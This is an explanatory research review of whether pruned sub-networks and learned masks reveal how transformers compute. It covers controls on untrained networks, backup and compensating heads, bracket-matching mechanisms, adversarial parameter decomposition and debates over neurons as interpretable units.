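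The calculation shows that 48 gates are too few to store the answers to thousands of new sentences, so the sub-network's ability to answer them must come mostly from the trained weights. This doesn't show that the model had already assembled the hierarchical rule, because a search over the 2^48 possible gate settings could find a combination of heads that the full model doesn't use.

One way to test whether pruning reveals an existing hierarchical computation or creates one would be to find the smallest number of gates that must close to raise the full model's generalisation accuracy from 30% to 100%. If one or two are enough, the full model was probably already running the computation, and other heads were overriding it. If it takes a particular set of twenty, the search contributed much more to the computation by selecting which heads to remove. The Gen-prune mask doesn't show this minimum,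 because the penalty on open gates also removes heads that don't affect the answer.

### Masks over single weights

The gate counts are very different for the networks used for two visual or grammatical checks. Lepori and colleagues' mask had 19,398,656 gates when it covered only the last stage of a ResNet50, and 12,845,056 when it covered all of BERT-Small.

In each example of the paper's language tasks, the goal is to pick the odd one out of four sentences, so the answer contains two bits. The training set for subject–verb agreement has 9,500 examples, or 19,000 bits, and the one for reflexive pronouns has 2,500 examples, or 5,000 bits. A BERT-Small mask therefore has more than 600 gates for every bit in the agreement answers and about 2,500 for every bit in the pronoun answers. A mask of this size has room to memorise every answer many times over, so counting can't rule anything out here.

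Sparsity reduces this room, but not nearly enough. The smallest mask on a BERT-Small without pretraining kept only 24,805 of 12.8 million weights, about 0.2%. But specifying which weights to keep still takes roughly 260,000 bits, about 50 times the information in the 2,500 answers used to train the mask.

Lepori and colleagues tested their sub-networks on separate examples, but a mask that creates a new ability, as the supermasks do, would also pass that test. The same concern applies to the masks that Kumon and Yanaka trained over individual weights to translate new kinds of sentence.

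A pruning search may have the capacity to build an ability from scratch without having done so. If the network was trained on the task, it may already contain a solution that is much easier to find, and the optimiser may use that instead. The usual test is to run the same search on a network that never learned the task.

### Searching untrained networks

Ahuja and colleagues also ran their three searches on transformers with random weights, and all of them failed. They take this as further evidence that pruning doesn't introduce the behaviours. However, the number of gates already made success very unlikely. An untrained transformer also has random word vectors and a random output layer, and the mask can't change either, so the search would have to find heads that happened to turn meaningless inputs into the right auxiliary.

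The control was a much more serious test for Lepori and colleagues, and its results were mixed. They ran the same mask training on untrained ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks. In both, it found sub-networks that did better on the check they were trained for than on the other check. In a trained network, this pattern would count as evidence of a separate subroutine.

The table shows how many subroutines gave significantly different results, at the 5% level, in trained and untrained networks.

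| Network | Subroutines | Difference in what the sub-network can do | Difference in what the rest can do after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| BERT-Small | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The performance of ResNet50's sub-networks does not indicate whether the network had been trained. The removal test is more informative, but it separates trained from untrained networks for only half the subroutines. In the untrained ResNet50s, the leftover weights scored at chance on both checks, as expected of weights that had never learned either.

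In the untrained BERT-Small networks, removing the sub-network for one check often left weights that still did well on that check and badly on the other, the opposite of what a separate subroutine would produce. This reversal makes the comparison between trained and untrained models look more favourable than it is. For the verb check in subject–verb agreement, removing the sub-network from the trained models had no significant effect, so much of the highly significant difference between trained and untrained models must come from the untrained models' odd results.

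The comparison also favours the trained networks because each trained result comes from the best of 24 search settings, whereas Lepori and colleagues reused those settings on the untrained networks without a new search. This selection could explain some of the gap, and running a separate search over 24 settings for the untrained networks would show how much.

### Why a trained control is stronger

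A failed search on a random network shows only that pruning couldn't build the whole system from random weights. Pruning a trained model might still assemble the rule from parts the model learned for other purposes, which a random network doesn't have.

When Cao and colleagues probed for sentence structure, their pruning search did clearly better on a random BERT that kept its trained word vectors than on a fully random one. This suggests that a search can do more with a control that retains more learned material, so using a fully random network as the control underestimates what the search can add.

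A competent network that had no reason to learn the rule is a better control than a random network. Ahuja and colleagues trained such models with disambiguating examples, so the failed searches on those models are stronger evidence than the ones on random networks.

Even this control isn't perfect. Training on examples that contradict a rule may remove parts the rule would need, including parts that an ambiguous model learned for unrelated reasons. The search might then fail in the control because those parts are missing, even if the ambiguous model had never combined them into the rule either. A model trained on different data that neither supports nor contradicts the rule would avoid this problem.

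Lepori and colleagues already had networks suited to this kind of control. Their ResNet50s trained on "inside" and the number of shapes had learned to compare images of shapes, but the task did not require them to detect whether two shapes touch. Searching those networks for a "touching" sub-network would show how well a mask over millions of weights can build a touching detector from general visual features. If that sub-network performed as well as the ones found in networks trained to detect touching, finding those would be no evidence that training had created them.

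## Why removal without loss does not reveal the mechanism

Even if all the controls show that a sub-network's behaviour comes from the trained weights rather than from the search, the full model may not work the same way. An example with two attention heads illustrates why.

As in the invented walrus example, suppose head A adds 2 to a score, head B adds −3, and the model answers hierarchically if the total is above 0. The full model's total is −1, so it answers linearly. With B switched off, the total is 2, so the remaining sub-network answers hierarchically. A search that rewards hierarchical answers finds this sub-network, even though the full model never gave those answers.

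Switching off A instead lowers the total from −1 to −3, and the answer stays linear. Someone who removed heads one at a time and checked only whether the answer changed would conclude that A does nothing, although it pushes towards the hierarchical answer on every sentence.

Now suppose each head adds 2, and the model answers hierarchically only if the total is above 1. The full model scores 4, either head alone scores 2, and with both switched off the score is 0. Either head can be removed without loss, but not both. A search that penalises every open gate will keep one head and drop the other, and which one it keeps may depend on the random seed.

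### Sufficient, necessary and used

A part is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour remains when all other maskable parts are switched off. It is necessary if switching it off alone destroys the behaviour. It is used if it contributes to the behaviour in the intact model. In the duplicate pair, where both heads add 2, each head is sufficient, neither is necessary, and the model uses both.

Pruning tests sufficiency. When a Gen-prune sub-network scores 100%, the heads that remain are enough to give the hierarchical answers. Removing heads one at a time tests necessity. Neither procedure tests use directly, and doing both may not settle it. Compare the duplicate pair with a backup pair, in which A always adds 2 but B adds 2 only when A is off:

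| | Score with both heads | Without A | Without B | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pair | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Backup pair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With the threshold at 1, the two models give the same answers under all four masks, so an experimenter who tried every mask and recorded only the answers could not tell them apart. Yet in the intact model, B contributes to the answer in the duplicate pair and is inactive in the backup pair. The intact models' scores do differ, which is a good reason to record probabilities as well as accuracy.

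*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the term OR gate for an arrangement where either of two parts is enough. Standard circuit-finding methods often detect only part of such a gate, so they return different circuits on different runs and leave out parts that matter.

Whether a head is necessary also depends on whether the rest of the model may adjust to its removal. Wen and colleagues suggest that this explains why two earlier studies disagreed. One study disabled BERT's heads one at a time, with everything else fixed, and found that the most important heads usually had no readable attention pattern. In the other, Voita and colleagues let the remaining weights adapt during pruning, and most of the heads that survived had recognisable functions. Adaptation makes the test more natural, since nobody trains a model to work after suddenly losing one head. But if the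 remaining heads change a lot, the researcher is no longer studying the original heads.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

GPT-2 contains something close to the backup pair. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three heads, called name movers, that help produce the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, which was originally 2.57. Removing all three name movers changed the margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads made up for the loss. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

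They also prove that measurements of each part in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. In the backup pair, B's output is 0 and removing it changes nothing, which is just what we would see from a head with no function. Their remedy is to measure each head's effect twice:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the full model

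If we measure effect by the change in score, B's effect grows by 2 − 0 = 2 in the backup pair. The growth is 0 for an irrelevant head, and also 2 − 2 = 0 for B in the duplicate pair, because B was contributing all along.

Ranking GPT-2's heads by growth put a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking them by the effect of removing each head from the full model did so 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. When Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. However, someone must specify the main heads before the method can be used.

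A pruned sub-network is missing many heads, so we would expect backup heads to compensate for them. The full model may hardly use some of the heads that remain after a search.

Not every circuit seems to have a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, after the connections of a circuit for animacy (whether something is a living being) were deleted, a second search found no strong compact backup. That search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

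### Compensation without a backup

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer of a language model is removed, another compensates. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and would have been an obvious explanation for why backups develop.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied the effect of removing single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right next word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The model compensated to some degree for the removal of many heads in later layers. This compensation was usually partial and varied a lot from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

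Some of the compensation comes from rescaling and doesn't require any other head or neuron to change what it does. A transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size before producing its scores. Removing a head tends to shorten that vector, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of the total. They also studied a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model, where only the rescaling could compensate. Replacing the head's output with zero sometimes raised the right word's score, even though the head had been supporting that word.

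This last step multiplies the scores of all words by almost the same factor. It can lower a pruning loss by making the model more confident, but in question formation it can hardly change which auxiliary has the highest score. The rescaling inside earlier layers could have larger effects, because later heads take the result as input.

Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation for compensation unlikely, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that some parts of a model always oppose the answer, and that removing a part which supports the answer reduces this opposition, so no part has to switch on to compensate.

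They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in those neurons by degrees, and measured how much various later parts then helped the right verdict. Within the range that natural inputs produce, the result was close to a straight line:

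contribution = c + γλ

λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons carry no information about truth, and −1 when they have the value for the opposite verdict. The constant c is what the later part contributes without the signal. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it opposes the signal and does so less as the signal weakens.

Of the 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion won't hold for parts in general, since Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose output weights favour or suppress words connected with truth. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. This is evidence against a backup that switches on, because its contribution would stay flat until the signal was nearly gone and then jump.

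A linear rule can also describe a part that looks dormant. With c = 2 and γ = −2, the part contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 when the signal is gone, as B does in the backup pair. So the growth that Gong and colleagues measured and this linear rule could both correctly describe the same head. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. It is unknown whether the rule holds for longer outputs or very different tasks.

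The same scale shows a problem with zero ablation. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, doesn't distinguish them, so for the true statement λ equals the neuron's value minus 4. Setting the neuron to 0 gives λ = −4, which pushes the signal far past the value for "false" instead of removing it. On the false statement, the same zero gives λ = +4 and pushes the model towards the right verdict. Mean ablation would set the neuron to about 4 and come much closer to removing the signal.

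Gen-prune also used zero ablation, so closing some of its gates may have pushed the model towards the hierarchical answer in the same way.

### Matching brackets without looking for the match

Even without masks, a model's answers do not reveal its mechanism, because very different computations can produce the same outputs. Wen and colleagues worked out a detailed example using strings with several types of bracket, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not.

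To predict a closing bracket, a model must identify the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. The obvious mechanism is a head that attends to that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported heads that do roughly this. Wen and colleagues asked what a two-layer transformer needs for this task. They assumed that its first layer supplies each bracket's type and depth, meaning the number of brackets open at that point. In the second layer, each earlier bracket contributes an attention weight w times a vector v to the final position.

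A matched pair makes no difference to what can come next, so its two contributions should cancel:

w(open) × v(open) + w(close) × v(close) = 0

This is the simplest form of the balance condition. Wen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model must satisfy it to predict perfectly at every length. They also show how to build a perfect predictor from any attention pattern that keeps the ratio of the two weights the same, whichever closing bracket comes last.

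The condition is necessary because even a small remainder from each matched pair would add up. In a string with a thousand copies of the same pair, the total would obscure the information about the unmatched bracket.

The formula restricts the sum but allows many different attention weights. If an opening bracket passes on 3 and its partner passes on −2, the weights must be in the ratio 2 to 3. If they pass on 3 and −3, equal weights will work. A head can therefore solve the task while attending equally to every bracket in the string, a pattern that does not reflect nesting. In "[()", if "[" passes on a, "(" passes on b and ")" passes on −b, the sum is a. This identifies "[" as the unmatched bracket, so the next closing bracket has to be "]".

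Ordinary training also produces varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starts, and all of them predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings like those in training. On a measure of how much two attention patterns differ, pairs of these models averaged about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for pairs of patterns made from random numbers. But the average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth.

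A readable attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a transformer only to copy strings of brackets. One of its layers attended mainly to closing brackets, as if it were tracking structure, although copying doesn't require that.

We can't infer what a pruned sub-network's surviving heads should look like from the fact that it gives hierarchical answers, or work out how it produces those answers from how the heads look. Repeating the search on varied inputs may not reveal separate mechanisms either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that such searches return circuits with different parts that are interchangeable.

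### A head that predicts a rule and holds it back

Li and colleagues compared many trained models, instead of examining one in detail, to find out whether a model's attention on familiar data reveals which rule it will follow on new data. They used the 270 bracket classifiers and 79 question-formation models described earlier, all at least 99% accurate on familiar data. As before, high accuracy on the new strings means that a classifier checks the nesting instead of only counting brackets.

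A string is badly nested if, reading from left to right, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at any position. In ")(", this happens at the first position. Li and colleagues found heads that, at the end of a string, gave either reliably more or reliably less attention to such violations than to the other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

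These heads were a good sign that a model would check the nesting. Among the 180 classifiers with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the new strings. However, only 68% of all the models that scored above 50% had such a head.

In question formation, the head taken as a sign of hierarchical generalisation is one that attends to the main clause's auxiliary. The scores that Li and colleagues report imply that about 45 of the 59 models with such a head generalised hierarchically, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without one. The head is therefore a useful clue to how a model generalises, but far from a reliable test.

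Looking inside the bracket classifiers helped most when predicting the behaviour of models with new settings. A predictor that used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay ranked a random nesting model above a random other model 95% of the time, against 85% for a predictor that used the heads themselves. But when Li and colleagues tested both on models with a combination of depth and weight decay that they had left out, the settings-based predictor fell to 54%, about chance, while the head-based one still reached 73%.

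They then tested whether the bracket classifiers depended on these attention patterns, by forcing every head to attend equally to all positions up to the current one. The outcome depended on which of two types of hierarchical head a model had:

- Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. In models with these heads, flattening the attention lowered accuracy on the new strings.
- Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the final position is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the other positions. All the new strings end with equal numbers of brackets, so there these heads attend away from the violations. In models with these heads, flattening the attention raised accuracy.

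Both types of head are associated with the nesting rule, but sign-matching heads work against it. They resemble head B in the opening example, which added −3, except that most of these models follow the rule anyway. Li and colleagues found similar but weaker effects when they flattened one head at a time, and the same pattern when they replaced the attention with its average.

For this comparison, however, Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings, as the forecasts do, removing either type tended to lower accuracy. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. An observer using only familiar data would therefore not pick out exactly the heads that hold the rule back.

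Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are leftovers from early training, because weight decay makes them more common.

### No loss on which data?

Flattening all the attention in the bracket classifiers reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average. The effects on new strings were often large, and their correlation with the effects on familiar strings was only 0.24. Someone who tested these models only on familiar strings would have concluded that their attention patterns hardly mattered.

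Li and colleagues suspect that the models have backup circuits that compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that a model can apply both of the rules that give the right answer on ambiguous data. As with the duplicate pair, it can then lose either one without making an error on that data, and the loss will show only on data where the rules disagree.

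Train-prune and the removal of early core heads from BERT both barely changed accuracy on familiar examples but lowered it on unfamiliar ones. "Pruned without loss" therefore means little unless we know which examples the loss was measured on.

In the question-formation models, by contrast, disabling the telltale heads had almost no effect, even on new sentences. The heads may be by-products of learning the hierarchical rule, or they may help apply it while other heads can do the same work. These experiments can't tell which is true, for the reason Gong and colleagues give. One way to find out would be to remove other heads first and then see whether the telltale heads become important.

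### Prediction or causal explanation

A description is mechanistically faithful to the degree that it matches the full model's computation as well as its outputs. "This model checks nesting with its hierarchical heads" is therefore a poor description of a model whose sign-matching heads interfere, although someone using it can still correctly predict what the model will do.

Li and colleagues argue that forecasting is a worthwhile goal separate from causal explanation. They compare it to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to the effects of painkillers by studying a population, without editing anyone's genes. Editing can also mislead, because one common technique sets off a defence against tumours in the edited cells, so experimenters unknowingly favour cells in which that defence is broken. Ablation has a similar weakness because it puts a model into a state it was never in before.

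They acknowledge that the approach requires many models trained in similar ways, with known behaviour on the new data. Nobody has hundreds of copies of a large language model. A forecast also doesn't show what to change in a model. If an engineer noticed that sign-matching heads are associated with the nesting rule and strengthened them, the model would probably get worse at nesting.

There is also evidence that causal tests improve forecasts. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether individual answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be right. They used five tasks and altered each task's prompts in two ways, such as by adding typing errors or changing the language.

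Their best method starts from an intermediate quantity that earlier work showed the model uses, such as the position of the right name in a sentence like the one about Mary and John. It takes the model's internal vector for that quantity from the new prompt and inserts it into the model's run on a prompt the model handles correctly. If the output then changes as it should, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

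This method came first in eight of the ten altered settings. When the name task used names in another language, the method ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one 99.7% of the time. The rate was 77% for the model's confidence and 61% for a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors without regard to which ones the model uses.

The advantage depends on knowing the mechanism. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, Huang and colleagues found no clear gain over using the model's confidence, probably because the questions have little in common except their format. Some vectors in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors badly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model easily computing the quantities these vectors represent, whether or not its final answer is right.

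These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. Huang and colleagues predicted one model's individual answers using a mechanism that others had already checked, whereas Li and colleagues predicted the general rule that each of many models follows. A part that the model uses is a natural place to look for the cause of a particular error, but a by-product that the model doesn't use can still indicate which rule it has learned, as long as the by-product reliably accompanies that rule.

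In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call for both kinds of test. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words might respond to "doctor" or to "male", and experiments on sentences like the training data cannot distinguish the two. The interpretation has to predict what happens in sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors. Researchers face the same problem with an attention head that might track either the main clause's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence.

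Forecasts of this kind are still weak for larger models on hard problems. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition to predict, partly from a model's internals, whether a model that answered an olympiad mathematics problem correctly would still do so if the problem were changed. They tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion weights. A classifier using the model's internal vectors was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and one using signals of the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time.

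## Stricter tests of whether a model uses a sub-network

Researchers can test a description of a model by using it to forecast behaviour on new inputs, and also by checking it against new masks. A pruning search stops at one mask that works, so looking only at that mask can miss a lot about the model.

Suppose a model answers hierarchically if a total is above 0 and linearly otherwise, and three heads add 2, 3 and −4. The full model's total is 1. A search that penalises open gates could keep only the first head, whose total of 2 gives the same answer. The other two heads look irrelevant because they nearly cancel. But if someone reopens only the third head's gate, the total falls to −2 and the answer becomes linear. The full model's hierarchical answer therefore depends on the second head offsetting most of the third, even though the search removed both.

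A stricter test would require the sub-network to give the same answer whichever closed gates someone reopens, and however far.

### Splitting the weights into removable pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. The method splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces that add up to the original, instead of masking heads. It trains the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any input.

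Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction in the incoming vector and writes one direction in response. If x is the incoming vector, the piece contributes

(v · x) u

where v is the direction it reads, u is the direction it writes, and v · x is a single number that measures how far x points along v. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (2, 3) is the sum of a piece with rows (2, 0) and (2, 0) and a piece with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). On the input (1, 0), the second piece contributes nothing, so removing all or half of it makes no difference. On the input (0, 1), it does all the work.

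A helper network then estimates which pieces matter. It takes the model's internal vectors and gives every piece an importance g, from 0 to 1, at every position in the text. The mask for a piece is

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 is always fully on. A piece with importance 0 can be off, on or anywhere in between, depending on r.

Training adjusts the pieces and the helper network together, to keep several quantities small:

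- the difference between the masked model's output probabilities and the original model's, when each r is random
- the same difference when an optimiser picks the values of r that make it as large as possible
- the number of important pieces at each position, with an extra charge for pieces that are important very often, which discourages a piece from combining unrelated computations
- the remainder of each matrix that the pieces leave out (the method treats this remainder as one more removable piece, so the sum is always exact)

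The optimiser that picks r is the adversary in the method's name. In the three-head example, it would find the combination with the third head on and the second off. The helper network would then have to mark the second head as important too.

Without such a requirement, a decomposition could fit perfectly without explaining how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine that, for each training example, someone invents a piece that reproduces the model's output and marks it as the only important piece for that example. The result is a lookup table, which can be built without looking inside the model. It fails the stricter test because switching on the pieces for other examples would ruin the output.

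However, an adversary with no limits would make the test too strict. A model may contain many inactive computations that each add a little noise, which normally averages out. An adversary that removed all the negative noise and kept all the positive noise could change the model's answer, even though the model was not using those computations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch, so that it has to find flaws that apply across texts.

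### Results on a small language model

They applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights, four layers and six heads per layer, which they had trained on ordinary text. The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these were important at any one position.

With only the important pieces switched on, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces reproduce much of the model's behaviour but also miss a good deal of it.

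The decomposition withstood a weak adversary much better than a strong one. The divergence from the original model's probabilities was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can still wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

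They also tested whether an adversary is still necessary when the pieces are fixed and only a mask is learned, which is much closer to ordinary pruning. After "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 58.6%. They searched for a small set of pieces that still predicts "her", once with an ordinary mask and once with random and adversarial settings for the pieces outside the set. The table gives the probability of "her" for each set.

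| Search | Pieces kept | Other pieces off | Other pieces at random settings | Other pieces set by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 6 | 89.5% | 96.9% | below 0.05% |
| Random and adversarial settings | 150 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 44.3% |

Four of the six pieces carry to the next word the information that the princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they do better than the full model, which is a warning sign, and an adversary limited to four steps destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six pieces are enough to produce the answer but leave out most of what the model does, such as suppressing other continuations. A search that used random settings instead of an adversary kept 14 pieces, and these failed just as badly.

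A second example doesn't require an adversary. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 54.7%. Removing a few pieces from the output of layer 1's attention cut this to 1.5%, so the full model depends on them. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same pieces from a pruned set of 158, with everything outside the set switched off, the probability stayed at about 100%. Someone who experimented only on the pruned version would have concluded that layer 1's attention was unnecessary.

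A faithful description should also help people change a model predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues edited the output of a single piece so that the model would complete any emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but fine-tuning a small add-on with 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. They had picked this task because a few pieces seemed to handle only emoticons.

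### The case against learned masks

Bushnaq and colleagues think it "very unlikely" that sub-networks found with ordinary learned masks are mechanistically faithful. In most such work, the learned mask is itself the ablation, so every part outside the sub-network stays off. If those parts didn't matter, switching them halfway on, or switching on only some of them, would also be harmless, but the usual methods don't test for this. They also object that researchers fit one mask to a whole dataset instead of finding which parts matter for each input, and that the masks follow the model's existing units, such as single weights, which may not be the units in which it computes.

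This argument is about earlier methods, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not test masks over attention heads. They tested masks over their own pieces, fitted to one prompt at a time. Fitting such a mask means choosing among thousands of pieces at each position, which leaves far more room for an accidental shortcut than fitting 48 head gates. Gen-prune also fits one mask to 100 sentences, which makes the mask less likely to depend on the quirks of a single sentence. Head masks may therefore be less misleading than the six-piece explanation of "her", but we would have to run the test to know by how much.

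The hard concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues partly answer the objection, because their randomness leaves some gates half-open during the search. But a gate that the search has firmly closed is almost always exactly 0, and the search objective favours closing gates firmly. The random settings also did not protect the explanation of "her", which suggests that a little noise in the gates is not enough.

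### Whether heads are the right unit

Each attention head has query and key matrices, which together determine the positions it attends to. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed these matrices into pieces for all six heads of a layer at once, so a piece could span one head or several. In layer 1, which they studied most closely, every query and key piece spanned more than one head.

They call this weak evidence, since a piece can have some weight in a head while having little effect there. The method may also encourage this result, because its penalty depends on the number of pieces and not on how many heads each one touches. One piece that spans six heads is therefore penalised less than six pieces with one head each.

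Their ablations are more convincing. Head 1 of layer 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so an ordinary analysis would classify it as a previous-token head. One query piece and one key piece account for much of this behaviour. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of the layer that had attended strongly to them, not only in head 1. These heads also seem to pick up mostly different information from those tokens, although the evidence is slight. Head 1 also attends to punctuation and line breaks through another key piece.

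Closing the gate on head 1 would therefore remove part of the previous-token behaviour along with part of some other behaviour, and a mask over whole heads can't separate the two. Some computations are less spread out across heads. For example, the pieces that connect "it" or "there" to a following "is" act mainly in head 3, with a small contribution in head 5, so a head mask could isolate that computation fairly well.

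If choosing the main clause's auxiliary is also spread over several heads, a hierarchical sub-network would have to keep all of them, along with anything else they do, and a linear sub-network might need some of the same heads for those other functions. Gen-prune and Train\Gen-prune show that pruning whole heads can separate the two kinds of answer in these models, but not that any head works for only one rule.

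### The return to single neurons

Bushnaq and colleagues started from the common view that a network's own units are often poor units of explanation, because one unit can take part in several unrelated computations. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged this view for neurons, the units inside the feed-forward steps. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, have one main job, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much importance a reader gives to weak activity. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that also employs four of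 the decomposition paper's eight authors.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

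If neurons mostly have one function, they might make better units for a mask than heads do. But these results concern the feed-forward steps, so they don't contradict the finding that attention computations span several heads. A circuit can also be large even if its neurons are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which are related to the fact.

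The evidence that models use few neurons at a time also rests on one mask per input. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a model with 35 billion weights raised its loss by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that the weak activations don't matter much when they are all removed together. But some could still matter individually and cancel out as a group, like the heads that add 3 and −4.

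The result also varies with model size. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. An explanation in terms of neurons could therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron gets easier to read.

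### Models trained to have small circuits

All these methods look for structure in a finished model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead tried to make the structure simpler from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model has few connections, so it can't easily spread a computation over hundreds of other neurons.

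They then pruned the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. The mask covered very small parts, such as single neurons and single numbers in a head's vectors, and they used mean ablation. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

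Gao and colleagues tested each circuit in two ways. The circuit could still do the task when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values, and the model did the task badly when only the circuit was removed. Many pruning studies report only the first result. The two tests rule out a full backup elsewhere in the model, but they cover only two masks, and an adversary could also try masks that keep parts of both the circuit and the rest of the model.

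One of the tasks is to close a Python list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. Gao and colleagues reduced the circuit by hand to seven parts and four connections, merging a few that seemed redundant. It works like this:

1. Each opening bracket produces a signal in a head in layer 2.
2. That head attends almost equally to every position, so its output is the average of the signal over the whole text so far. More opening brackets give a higher average.
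3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a fixed threshold. If the average is high enough, it makes the double bracket that closes a nested list more likely.

Wen and colleagues had proved that a transformer can match brackets with uniform attention, and here a trained model counts them that way.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so the circuit should fail on long lists. If an opening bracket counts as 1, any other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15, then two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, which correctly gives "]]". In 40 tokens they average 0.05, so the model should wrongly choose "]". Gao and colleagues found this failure in the unpruned model. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list.

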